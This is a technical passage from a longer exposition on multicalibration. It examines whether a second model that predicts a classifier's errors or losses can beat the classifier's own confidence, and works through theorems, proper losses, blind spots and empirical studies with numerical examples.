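The difference matters for small groups. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.3 on a group with 1% of the inputs, and let c be 1 on that group and 0 elsewhere. Then β is 0.003, and the simple bound guarantees an advantage of 0.000009. But E[c²] is 0.01, so the best multiple of c is 0.3c. Adding it raises the error estimate in the group by the full 0.3 and gives an advantage of 0.0009, a hundred times what the simple bound guarantees.

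### Models with more than two labels

The proof uses only the confidence, whether the answer was right, and the error predictor's estimate. It doesn't depend on the number of possible labels, so the result also holds for an image classifier that chooses among a thousand object names. Gollakota and colleagues write their proof for two labels and say that many of their results extend to more.

With two labels, a multicalibration failure of the confidence s is also a multicalibration failure of p. The difference y − p equals s − a where the predicted label is 0 and a − s where it is 1. So we can turn a witness against s into a witness against p by reversing its sign where the predicted label is 1.

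When there are three or more labels, the result covers only the label the model predicts. Suppose a model gives each picture in a set a 60% chance of showing a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a fox, when the true chances are 60%, 10% and 30%. The model answers "cat" and is wrong 40% of the time, which matches its self-estimate. No error predictor with the same information can improve on that estimate, even though the model has swapped the chances of dog and fox. A doctor who wants to know which disease to test for second would need a stronger guarantee that also covers the labels the model didn't predict.

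### The theorem for a class of error predictors

In practice, people choose a type of error predictor, such as decision trees of a certain depth, and train the best one they can find. The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues, Theorem 4.1, therefore compares the best advantage in a whole class with the multicalibration error over a matching class of weight functions. For 0–1 error, it involves three classes:

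- F is any class of error predictors f with values from 0 to 1. They may use the prediction, the input, or further representations of the input.
- C contains one weight function for each f in F, namely f − (1 − s), with the sign reversed where the predicted label is 1.
- F′ contains all mixtures (1 − t) · (1 − s) + t · f, for f in F and t from −1 to 1, with values outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to its nearest end.

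The theorem is

½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error of p over C ≤ √(largest advantage in F′).

The reversed sign in C converts between mistakes of the confidence and mistakes of p. For other losses, a different factor takes its place.

Applying the first half of the proof to the best error predictor in F gives the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand inequality, we take the f whose weight function gives the largest error and move the self-estimate a small step towards f, or away from it if the average is negative. The resulting mixture of f and the self-estimate always belongs to F′ but may not belong to F.

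A variation on the two-group example shows why the theorem needs the mixtures. Suppose F contains a single error predictor, which gives 0 in A and 0.4 in B. It changes the self-estimate of 0.2 in the right direction in both groups, but by twice the right amount. Its δ is −0.2 in A and 0.2 in B, so its advantage is 2 × 0.02 − 0.04 = 0. Judged by its squared error alone, it has found nothing, although δ is a witness of size 0.02. Mixing it with the self-estimate gives these results:

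| Weight t on the error predictor | Estimate in A | Estimate in B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| 0 (self-estimate only) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.0008 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 1 (error predictor only) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

An even mixture recovers the correct estimates and the full advantage of 0.01. The proof uses t = 0.02, the size of the witness, which guarantees an advantage of 0.0004. For this class, the three quantities in the theorem are 0, 0.02 and 0.1. The theorem would be false with F in place of F′ on the right, because it would require 0.02 to be at most 0.

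Negative weights correct error predictors that give higher values where errors are rarer. For example, the error predictor that gives 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B has an advantage of −0.03. With t = −1, the mixture is 0.4 − f, which gives 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. An error predictor that does worse than the confidence can therefore still reveal a multicalibration failure.

Globus-Harris and colleagues proved a similar result two years earlier for models that predict the label. They assume that multiplying a function in the class by a constant, or adding a constant to it, gives another function in the class. This assumption serves the same purpose as the mixtures. Linear functions and regression trees meet it, and two extra parameters are enough to make a neural network meet it. In one direction, their theorem also requires the original predictor to be calibrated, because they use the competing function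 h itself as the witness. Gollakota and colleagues use the difference between the two estimates instead, so they don't need the original predictor to be calibrated.

Someone who has trained an error predictor can look for a failure without trying mixtures, by averaging δ · (e − 1 + s) over new cases. For the predictor that gives 0 and 0.4, this average is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.0025 on 1,000 cases, so it clearly shows the failure even though the predictor's advantage is zero. The average is also a more sensitive test than the advantage when the estimates are correct. For the predictor that gives 0.1 and 0.3, both the average and the advantage are 0.01, but on 1,000 cases the standard error of the average is about 0.0012, half that of the advantage.

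### The largest possible advantage

The theorem gives bounds for any class of error predictors. If the class contains every function of the available features φ, including the confidence, the largest advantage has an exact formula.

The advantage is largest when the error predictor gives the true error rate. If acc(φ) is the share of cases with features φ that the model gets right, that rate is 1 − acc(φ), and the self-estimate 1 − s misses it by the gap between s and acc(φ). Therefore

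largest advantage = E[(s − acc(φ))²].

This is the mean squared gap between the confidence and the true accuracy given the features. It equals the calibration loss plus the grouping loss. Adding features can raise it but never lower it.

A restricted class of error predictors may fall far short of this ceiling. In the four-cell example, the confidence is off by 0.3 in every cell, so the ceiling for predictors that use both attributes is 0.09. Decision trees of depth two reach it. But a predictor that adds a function of the first attribute to a function of the second has no advantage, even when mixed with the self-estimate.

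The ceiling is also the squared error that correcting the confidence would save. If g estimates the chance that an answer is wrong, then 1 − g estimates the chance that it is right, and

(a − (1 − g))² = (e − g)².

For any error predictor g, replacing the confidence s with 1 − g therefore lowers the Brier score by exactly the advantage of g. So if g beats s, 1 − g is a better confidence, and anyone who has the features g uses can replace s with it.

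The correction can also improve the answers. When there are only two labels and g exceeds one half, the other label is more likely to be right. In the four-cell example, switching the answer in the two cells where the error rate is 0.8 raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. With a thousand labels, an error estimate of 0.8 means the answer is probably wrong but doesn't identify the right one.

Nobody can compute the ceiling for real data with many features, because few cases share exactly the same features and the true accuracy for each combination is unknown. But no error predictor can exceed the ceiling, so an advantage measured on new data estimates a lower bound on it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead get a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing the inputs into regions and comparing accuracy between regions at the same confidence. If the inputs with confidence 0.7 fall into two equal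 regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.01. It is larger if accuracy also varies within the regions.

This method needs two corrections, one for sorting confidences into wide bins and one for small samples. If confidences are correct and spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, putting them all in one bin makes their differences in accuracy look like a grouping loss of about 0.02, although there is none. In a region with 20 cases and an accuracy of 0.8, chance alone adds about 0.008 to the apparent loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of the binning effect and adjust for the small-sample bias.

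Neither approach gives an upper bound. If an error predictor does not beat the confidence, the confidence may be correct, or the predictor may be too simple to find what is wrong.

### How far apart are the two bounds?

A witness of size β guarantees an advantage of at least β², and an advantage is at most twice the size of the witness it provides. For β = 0.01, these limits are 0.0001 and 0.02, which differ by a factor of 200.

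The same two limits apply to ordinary calibration, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They ask how much one can lower the squared error of p by adjusting each prediction, when the adjustment depends only on p and changes gradually with it. The saving is at least the square of the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error. Two small examples show that neither limit can be improved:

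- Half of all labels are 1, and the predictor always gives 0.6. The smooth calibration error is 0.1, and the best adjustment saves 0.1² = 0.01.
- One input always has label 0 and another, equally common, always has label 1. The predictor gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The smooth calibration error is 0.0049, and the best gradual adjustment, to 0.48 and 0.52, saves 0.0097, almost twice as much.

In the second example, an abrupt adjustment to 0 and 1 would remove all the error. Requiring adjustments to change gradually rules this out but also keeps the measured calibration error small. Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to adjustments that also depend on the input, which covers multicalibration.

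Without restrictions on the weight functions, the multicalibration error is the mean absolute gap between the confidence and the true accuracy, while the largest advantage is the mean squared gap. The largest advantage then lies between β² and β. Its place in that range depends on how the gaps are spread over the inputs:

| Where the confidence is wrong | Multicalibration error | Largest advantage |
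|---|---|---|
| By 0.01 on every input | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| By 0.1 on 10% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| By 0.5 on 2% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| By 1 on 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The advantage an error predictor can gain over a model's confidence can be very different in size from the model's multicalibration error, as the table shows. If the model is slightly overconfident everywhere, the possible advantage is close to zero. It is a hundred times as large for a model with the same multicalibration error that is certain of its answer, and always wrong, on 1% of inputs. Rabanser and Papernot's summary of the theorem, which says that an advantage is possible exactly when there is a multicalibration violation "of similar magnitude", does not reflect this difference.

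Gollakota and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's loss better than the model itself does is "no easier (and not much harder)" than auditing the model. It is no easier because any method that finds error predictors with an advantage also finds witnesses, with one extra subtraction. So if auditing a class of weight functions is computationally hard, finding an advantage in the matching class of error predictors is hard too. It is not much harder because turning a witness into an error predictor takes only a multiplication and an addition.

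"Not much harder" refers to computation, however, and the advantage may be much harder to confirm with data. Suppose a model has confidence 0.8 everywhere and is right 79% of the time. Someone who knows nothing else can gain an advantage of at most 0.0001, which would take more than 25,000 test cases to reach twice its standard error. Testing the witness directly, by comparing average confidence with accuracy, would take about a quarter as many.

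The equivalence also suggests a practical way to audit a model. Gollakota and colleagues propose training an error predictor with any standard regression software and checking whether it beats the self-estimate. The auditor doesn't need a list of groups, because the regression searches for the regions where the confidence is wrong. If the error predictor beats the self-estimate, δ shows where those regions are. If it doesn't, the auditor should still average δ · (e − 1 + s), in case the error predictor has overshot.

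### Multicalibrated models can have unpredictable errors

The theorem is about whether a predictor of a model's errors can beat the model's own confidence, not how accurately anyone can predict those errors. If a model gives 0.5 to every coin flip, its confidence is multicalibrated for every group one can define before the flip, yet its errors are unpredictable. This is a counterexample to Rabanser and Papernot's description of strong multicalibration as "equivalent to learning an accurate predictor of one's own loss".

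The reverse also fails. Suppose a model has confidence 0.5 on every input, is always right in group A and is always wrong in group B, which is the same size. A second model that knows the groups can predict every error. Its advantage is 0.25, and the multicalibration error of the confidence is 0.5. The second model's success is evidence that the first model's confidence is not multicalibrated. This example also contradicts another claim by Rabanser and Papernot, that if an auxiliary network can predict a model's errors, the model's confidence must match its correctness well.

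The same passage ends with a version much closer to the theorem, in which a model is effectively multicalibrated when no auxiliary predictor can outperform its confidence. This version omits the conditions that the auxiliary predictors come from a stated class and that the class include their mixtures with the model's confidence.

The theorem compares two estimates of the error, and both may be poor. If the confidence s equals the true accuracy given all the available features, the squared error of the self-estimate is the average of s · (1 − s), and no error predictor that uses those features can have a smaller squared error. With two labels, that average is small only if the confidence is close to 1 on most inputs.

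Gollakota and colleagues draw a related distinction between giving calibrated estimates of a loss and predicting the loss itself, which they call "potentially a much harder task". For example, the two-group model's self-estimate is calibrated, but a second model with access to the groups predicts the errors better.

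## Does the result hold for losses other than 0–1 error?

Gollakota and colleagues prove their theorem for all bounded proper losses, including 0–1 error. 0–1 error counts every wrong answer the same, whether the model's confidence was 0.51 or 0.99. A bank that sets interest rates from a model's probabilities needs a finer measure, because a wrong forecast of 0.99 costs it more than a wrong forecast of 0.51. It can use a loss ℓ(y, v) that depends on the label y and the prediction v, and train a second model, called a loss predictor, to estimate that loss for each applicant.

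### Proper losses

A loss is proper if a forecaster who believes that label 1 has probability q can't lower the expected loss by reporting anything other than q. It is strictly proper if every other report raises the expected loss. McCarthy first stated this condition clearly in 1956, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Squared loss, (y − v)² for label y and forecast v, is strictly proper. So is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual label. The 0–1 error is proper but not strictly proper. If q is 0.8, for example, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 lead to the same predicted label and so to the same error.

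If label 1 really occurred with probability p, a forecast of p would have an expected loss of

H(p) = p · ℓ(1, p) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0, p).

This function is the generalised entropy of the loss, and it serves as the model's self-estimate. For 0–1 error it is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the familiar 1 − s. Subtracting H(p) from the actual loss leaves (1 − p) · (ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p)) when the label is 1 and −p · (ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p)) when it is 0. In both cases,

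ℓ(y, p) − H(p) = (y − p) · (ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p)).

For a proper loss, the last factor is the slope of H. Differentiating H(p) gives ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p) plus a second term, the rate at which the expected loss changes as the forecast moves away from the true probability p. That term is zero, because p is the best forecast when p is the true probability. The general identity is therefore

ℓ(y, p) − H(p) = (y − p) · H′(p).

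| Loss | H(p) | H′(p) | H and H′ at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | p(1 − p) | 1 − 2p | 0.16 and −0.6 |
| Log | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | ln((1 − p)/p) | 0.50 and −1.39 |
| 0–1 | the smaller of p and 1 − p | 1 if p is below one half, otherwise −1 | 0.2 and −1 |

For squared loss at p = 0.8, the identity gives 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04 when the label is 1 and 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64 when it is 0, which are the correct losses. The entropy of 0–1 error has a kink at p = 0.5, where its slope could be any number from −1 to 1. Treating a prediction of exactly 0.5 as label 1 sets the slope there to −1.

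### How the loss changes the advantage

The proof for 0–1 error carries over, with H(p) replacing 1 − s and H′(p) replacing the sign that depends on the predicted label. If a loss predictor f has advantage α, then (f − H(p)) · H′(p) witnesses a multicalibration failure of size at least α/2. Conversely, a multicalibration failure helps predict the loss only to the extent that it occurs where H′(p) is far from zero.

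At any single prediction p, the loss has just two possible values, one for each label. Predicting the loss there is the same task as predicting the label on a different scale, and H′(p) sets the scale. If r is the true rate of label 1 given everything the loss predictor can see, including p, the largest possible advantage is

E[(r − p)² · H′(p)²].

Here is that advantage for a model that always makes the same prediction and is wrong by 0.1 about the rate of label 1:

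| Prediction | 0–1 error | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.0192 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0867 |

With squared loss, a gap at 0.95 counts 81 times as much as the same gap at 0.55. Two people who audit the same model with different losses may therefore disagree about where its worst problems are, even if both train perfect loss predictors.

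The theorem doesn't cover the log-loss column because it assumes losses between 0 and 1, which keeps H′(p) between −1 and 1, and log loss has no upper limit. Gollakota and colleagues say log loss needs "some further care and constraints on predicted probabilities". One option is to keep all predictions between 0.01 and 0.99, which limits the loss to 4.6, and then divide the loss by 4.6. This divides every advantage by about 21, so the 0.0192 in the table becomes 0.0009.

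### Blind spots

Where H′(p) is zero, the loss is the same for both labels. Gollakota and colleagues call such a prediction a blind spot. A forecast of 0.5 always has a squared loss of 0.25, which equals its self-estimate, so no loss predictor can improve on it, even if every label turns out to be 1.

In the four-cell example, where every prediction is 0.5, someone who sees both attributes can gain an advantage of 0.09 for 0–1 error but none for squared loss.

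*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can be an omnipredictor, good for many losses at once, without being right on average. In its example, half of the inputs always have label 0 and receive a prediction of 0.5, and the other half always have label 1 and receive a prediction of 1. The average prediction is 0.75, although only half of the labels are 1. The example is also an extreme case of a blind spot. The predictor's squared loss is 0.25 on the first half and 0 on the second, which exactly matches its self-estimate. But its predicted label is 1 everywhere, so it is wrong on the whole first half, where its self-estimate of 0–1 error is only 0.5. The possible advantage is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125.

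The 0–1 error avoids the blind spot at 0.5 only because the model breaks ties by a fixed rule. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for everything and 90% of the labels are 1. The tie rule makes its predicted label always 1, so it errs 10% of the time. An error predictor that always gives 0.1 has an advantage of (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. In general, the advantage of such a constant estimate is the squared distance of the base rate from 0.5. If the model instead broke ties by flipping a coin, it would be wrong half the time whatever the labels were, and nobody could predict its errors without seeing the coin.

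A strictly proper loss has at most one blind spot, because its entropy H curves downwards everywhere and so H′(p) can be zero at only one prediction. But a loss predictor can also gain little from miscalibration near that point. If a witness of size β involves only predictions where |H′(p)| is at least h, it guarantees an advantage of h²β². For squared loss and predictions outside 0.4–0.6, h is 0.2 and the guaranteed advantage is 0.04β².

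Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with a few strictly proper losses that have different blind spots. A lemma by Casacuberta and colleagues shows how to make them. Adding a constant times y to a proper loss keeps it proper, since the forecast has no effect on the added amount, but it moves the blind spot. For example, (y − v)² + 0.6y has a slope of 1.6 − 2v, which is zero at 0.8 instead of 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 now has a loss of 0.25 for label 0 and 0.85 for label 1, so the labels matter again. In the four-cell example, the possible advantage rises from 0 to 0.0324. No prediction is a blind spot for both losses, and at every prediction at least one of the slopes is 0.3 or more in absolute value. (To apply the theorem, one would divide the new loss by 1.6 to keep it below 1.)

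An auditor who only wants to find multicalibration failures can use an even simpler loss, ℓ(y, v) = y, which Casacuberta and colleagues mention. It ignores the forecast, so it is trivially proper. Its entropy is H(p) = p, which has slope 1 everywhere, so it has no blind spot. The self-estimate is then p itself, and the "loss predictor" is an ordinary model of the label. The audit checks whether a new regression predicts the labels better than p does, which is the comparison Globus-Harris and colleagues study. Predicting a particular loss makes more sense for someone who will bear that loss and wants to know where it will be high.

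### Classifiers that output only a label

Some programs, such as an X-ray program that answers only "tumour" or "no tumour", give no probability p from which to compute a self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues construct a p for such programs, which they call a latent predictor. It gives each input the true rate of label 1 among all inputs that receive the same answer. Suppose the program reads 1,000 X-rays. It answers "tumour" for 100, of which 70 have a tumour, and "no tumour" for 900, of which 45 have a tumour. The latent predictor is then 0.7 for "tumour" and 0.05 for "no tumour".

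Gollakota and colleagues assume that the program is swap-optimal so that they can treat its loss as a proper loss of the latent predictor. Swap-optimal means that replacing every instance of one answer with another would not lower the average loss. The X-ray program is swap-optimal. If only 40 of its 100 "tumour" answers were right, it would not be, because changing them all to "no tumour" would reduce the errors among those cases from 60 to 40. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a classifier is swap-optimal exactly when each of its answers is a best choice given the latent prediction. They consider the assumption weak because anyone can satisfy it by relabelling the answers after training. It isn't really needed for 0–1 error, since the identity holds with the actual error rate of each answer, even if that rate is above one half.

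The self-estimate in this example has only two values, an error rate of 0.3 for "tumour" and 0.05 for "no tumour". Someone has to measure both from labelled cases, because the program outputs neither. Each is correct on average for its answer, so a second model can gain nothing by rescaling them. Almost any information about which cases are hard will help, though. Suppose 100 of the "no tumour" X-rays are blurred and account for 29 of the 45 errors, while the 800 sharp ones account for the other 16. The error rate is then 0.29 for blurred X-rays and 0.02 for sharp ones, and an error predictor that only checks for blur has an advantage of 0.1 × 0.24² + 0.8 × 0.03² ≈ 0.0065.

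This advantage shows that the latent predictor is not multicalibrated, but it is little evidence about the program behind it. The program might compute an excellent probability for every X-ray, fully accounting for blur, and display only the label. An error predictor that recovered some of the information in that probability would easily beat the two error rates. Rabanser and Papernot use the average error for each output as their baseline, which is the coarse baseline described here when the output is only a label. Beating it is much weaker evidence of a fault than beating a well-calibrated confidence.

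### Many losses at once

A hospital, an insurer and a patient may all use one model but measure its mistakes with different losses. Training a separate loss predictor for each would take a lot of work. The self-estimate H(p) needs no extra training, because anyone can compute it from p for any loss. Gollakota and colleagues therefore ask whether one can train a single predictor whose self-estimates are hard to improve on for every loss in a large family.

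Their Theorem 5.3 covers all proper losses between 0 and 1 that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the loss never changes by more than the prediction does. There are infinitely many such losses, but Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim had shown that weighted sums of the same set of about 2/ε + 1 functions of p can approximate the slope of any of them to within ε, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 4. The algorithm needs a class F of loss predictors that contains the self-estimates and the negative of each of its members. It also needs a weak agnostic learner for F, which finds a function with a correlation of at least α/2 whenever some function in F has a correlation of at least α.

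The algorithm starts with a prediction of 0.5 for every input. For each fixed function g, it asks the learner for an f in F that correlates with g(p) · (y − p). If the learner finds one, the algorithm adds (α/2) · g · f to the predictions and starts again. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least α²/4, so there are at most 4/α² of them. When the learner finds nothing more, no loss predictor in F has an advantage above 16α + 4ε for any loss in the family. The bound comes from three steps:

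1. No f in F now has a correlation above α with any of the fixed functions times y − p. Replacing the fixed function with the slope of an actual loss raises this limit to at most 4α + ε.
2. A witness has the form (f − H(p)) · H′(p). Since both f and H belong to F, its size is at most twice that limit, or 8α + 2ε.
3. An advantage is at most twice the size of its witness, which gives 16α + 4ε.

With α = ε = 0.0005, the bound is 0.01, as large as the advantage in the two-group example. Reaching it could take 16 million corrections, and the proof uses a new sample for each one. Gollakota and colleagues assume a weak agnostic learner, arguing that someone who hopes to train loss predictors from F can reasonably be expected to have one. This argument is fair for classes people already use, but no fast learner is known for rich classes in general.

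The family also excludes some common losses. The 0–1 error jumps at one half, and log loss is unbounded. Squared loss can change twice as fast as the prediction, so it qualifies only after being halved, which cuts its advantages to a quarter of their size. The 0–1 error is easy to add because its slope is a single function. Including that function in the fixed list and the self-estimate 1 − s in F extends the same bound to it.

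The theorem builds on proper calibration, a condition from *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025). The proper calibration error of p is the largest absolute value of E[H′(p) · (y − p)] over all proper losses. By the general identity, this is the largest gap between a model's average loss and its average self-estimate. The paper shows that one can check it with thresholds alone. For each threshold, one averages y − p, with a plus sign for predictions below the threshold and a minus sign for those above it. The largest of these averages, in absolute value, is between half the proper calibration error and the full error.

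Proper calibration is weaker than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model uses 20 different predictions equally often and, from the lowest to the highest, label 1 is alternately 0.1 more common and 0.1 less common than predicted. Its ECE is 0.1. But neighbouring gaps cancel in every threshold test, so no test gives more than 0.01, and the average self-estimate is within 0.02 of the average loss for every proper loss. An error predictor that sees only p can still easily improve on the self-estimates case by case, by learning which predictions are too high and which too low. Its advantage for 0–1 error is 0.01. To rule out such an advantage, Gollakota and colleagues multiply each slope H′(p) by a further function that may depend on the prediction, the input or other features. They call the resulting condition "proper multicalibration".

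## When can an error predictor win, and when can it not?

An error predictor wins if its estimates have a lower squared error on new cases than the model's own confidence. It can win by at most the mean squared gap between that confidence and the model's true accuracy given the features the predictor can use. If the confidence already equals that accuracy, the predictor cannot win.

### Models that can't be beaten

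An error predictor that sees only a calibrated model's confidence can't beat the model's self-estimate, which is already the best estimate given that confidence. For example, a hospital that receives only calibrated confidences from a vendor can't improve on them with more data or a larger error predictor.

Extra features don't help either if the remaining errors are random given those features and the model's confidence already reflects that randomness, as when a model gives 0.5 to every coin flip.

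An error predictor also has little or no advantage if the model is already multicalibrated for the matching class of weight functions. The advantage is at most twice the multicalibration error, so a multicalibration error of 0.001 limits it to 0.002. This bound applies only to error predictors in that class, so a decision tree that is deeper or uses one more feature than the class allows may still win.

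### Weak models, new inputs and finer groups

Some models are too simple to represent the right probabilities. In the four-cell example, a logistic regression adds up the effects of the two attributes, so its best fit is 0.5 everywhere, however long it trains. A decision tree of depth two then has an advantage of 0.09. A neural network that could represent the pattern may leave the same advantage if its training stops too early.

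A good model can also lose its calibration when the inputs change. Gollakota and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one company trains a model and many customers use it on their own data, often without knowing what data the company trained it on. A customer can train an error predictor on its own cases, which reflect the change. If group B grows to 80% of the inputs in the two-group example, accuracy falls to 74% while the confidence stays at 0.8, so even an error predictor that always predicts a 0.26 chance of error has an advantage of 0.06² = 0.0036. Before the change, a constant estimate had no advantage. The error predictor can go out of date too if the inputs change again.

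An error predictor can also search finer groups than the model's developers did, or find patterns in the input that the model missed. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives an example with radiologists in place of the second model. It compares three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, on 500 chest X-rays, taking the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. The radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well over all 500 X-rays. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight algorithms answered "collapse", the radiologists' answers still helped to separate the patients who had the condition from those who didn't.

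The reported rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. For the first radiologist, they give these counts:

| Radiologist's answer | X-rays | Algorithms wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 113 | 24 | 21% |
| No collapse | 35 | 18 | 51% |

The radiologist was right on 107 of the 148 X-rays and the algorithms on 106, so replacing one with the other would barely change accuracy. The radiologist's answer still predicts the algorithms' errors better than a single error rate of 28% does, with an advantage of about 0.016 on these X-rays. That baseline is easy to beat because it uses the algorithms' answers but not their probabilities. Some of the advantage may also come from habits that radiologists share, since other radiologists decided which answers counted as correct.

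### Information the model never had

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did. A second model with outside information can win even against the best possible model of the X-ray. Gollakota and colleagues imagine a model trained on X-rays from many hospitals. A hospital using this model may lack the computing power to train a better one, but it has doctors' observations and patients' histories.

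*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studies 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, while physicians could also examine the patient. The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return after being sent home. If admission counts as a forecast of such an outcome, the physicians were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time.

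The physicians' decisions still contained information that the score lacked. Alur and colleagues used the boosting algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues to build a risk estimate that small regression trees could not substantially improve. This estimate sorted the patients into seven groups whose members such trees could barely distinguish. Among 724 patients held out for testing, the physicians' decisions remained correlated with the outcomes within these groups.

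A poor forecaster can still improve a model's predictions. Suppose 40% of a group of patients have a bad outcome and physicians admit half of the group. Of the patients they admit, 50% have a bad outcome, and of those they send home, 30% do. The physicians' decisions are right 60% of the time, no better than predicting a good outcome for everyone. But replacing the single estimate of 0.4 with 0.5 for admitted patients and 0.3 for the others lowers the mean squared error by 0.01. Alur and colleagues prove that the gain in such a group is at least four times the squared covariance between decision and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect multicalibration. Here the covariance is 0.05, so four times its square is 0.01, which equals the gain.

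On the test patients, adding the physicians' decisions lowered the squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362. Alur and colleagues don't consider this improvement significant, since the 95% intervals (0.128–0.161 and 0.121–0.154) overlap widely. Comparing the two estimates patient by patient would be a more sensitive test, because patients who are hard to predict raise both errors.

Some of the physicians' information may have come from the record itself, through patterns in its nine facts that trees of depth three can't represent. Ruling this out would require comparisons within groups of patients with identical records, but the 2,893 patients in the training data fell into 669 such groups, most with only a handful of members.

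*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* includes a similar case where people had more information than the algorithm. They saw photographs of teams that had tried to escape from a puzzle room and guessed which teams had succeeded. The algorithm had only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of guessers was right 67.3% of the time. But the guesses still correlated with success within each of the three groups of photographs that received similar predictions.

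### Experiments on tabular data

Gollakota and colleagues tested whether ordinary regression software finds an advantage where a model is miscalibrated. They used two public datasets, Credit Default (13 groups) and Bank Marketing (15 groups), with groups defined by combinations of features such as occupation, education and gender. For each model, they computed a smoothed calibration error in every group and took the largest as the model's multicalibration error.

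They trained six kinds of base model: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. For each base model, they trained four predictors of its squared loss, (y − p)²: a regression tree, boosted trees, support vector regression and a neural network with three hidden layers. Each predictor received both the input and the base model's prediction.

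For every kind of loss predictor, the advantage tended to be larger on base models with a larger worst-group error. The researchers then looked inside the groups, using only the neural network as loss predictor:

| Base models | Overall calibration | Advantage inside the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, support vector machine, decision tree | Poor | Larger in groups with more calibration error |
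| Logistic regression, random forest, neural network | Good | Negligible |

The decision trees were a surprise, since Gollakota and colleagues had listed them among the models that are usually well calibrated without any correction.

These results show that standard software can find the advantage in real data, at least for badly calibrated models on these two datasets. The theorem is proved, so it doesn't depend on them. Six base models on two datasets give only 12 values of the worst-group error, and the four loss predictors for each are not independent tests. Gollakota and colleagues report neither the correlation coefficient nor the number of test cases.

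The correlation also doesn't show that the loss predictors learned anything about groups. The three models with a clear advantage were poorly calibrated overall, so a loss predictor could have gained that advantage by learning a single curve from predictions to observed frequencies. To separate the two explanations, one could recalibrate each base model as a whole and then retrain the loss predictors.

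A negligible advantage does not show that a model is multicalibrated, either. At a prediction of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 between prediction and frequency allows an advantage of 0.0064 for squared loss. A gap of 0.02 allows only 0.00026, which would be hard to see on a plot that also shows the poorly calibrated models.

### How many test cases does it take to see a win?

Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor that is miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect its overall calibration much. Suppose these patients are 5% of the inputs. The model has 80% confidence in every answer, but it is right only 60% of the time for them and 80% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 79%, one point below its confidence.

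The largest possible advantage is 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. To reach it, an error predictor must give 0.4 for these patients and 0.2 for the rest. The two estimates then differ only on these patients. A wrong answer counts 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28 in favour of the error predictor, and a right answer counts 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12 against it. Over all inputs, the difference has a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. The mean is twice its standard error when

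0.002 = 2 × 0.045 / √n, which gives n ≈ 2,000.

Those 2,000 test cases include about 100 of the patients in question, with 40 errors where the confidence implies 20. Even then, the measured advantage has only about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because it is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80% chance takes about 4,000 cases. The numbers grow quickly for smaller groups and smaller gaps:

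| Share of inputs | Overconfident by | Largest advantage | Test cases for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 points | 0.008 | 500 |
| 5% | 20 points | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 10 points | 0.0005 | 6,800 |
| 1% | 20 points | 0.0004 | 10,000 |

All these figures are for a perfect error predictor. A real one needs training cases to find the group, and its mistakes reduce the advantage.

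An auditor who already suspects these patients can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on them directly. About 24 of the patients are enough to put the 20-point gap at two standard errors, compared with the 100 needed to see the advantage. An auditor who has an error predictor but no suspicion can average δ · (e − 1 + s), the witness from the proof, which takes about 560 cases in all.

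### Networks with a second output

Engineers built loss predictors into neural networks years before the theorem. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small module to several layers of a network and trained it to predict the network's loss on each picture. They used it for active learning, in which people label only the pictures likely to improve the network most. In each round, they added labels for the 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted loss.

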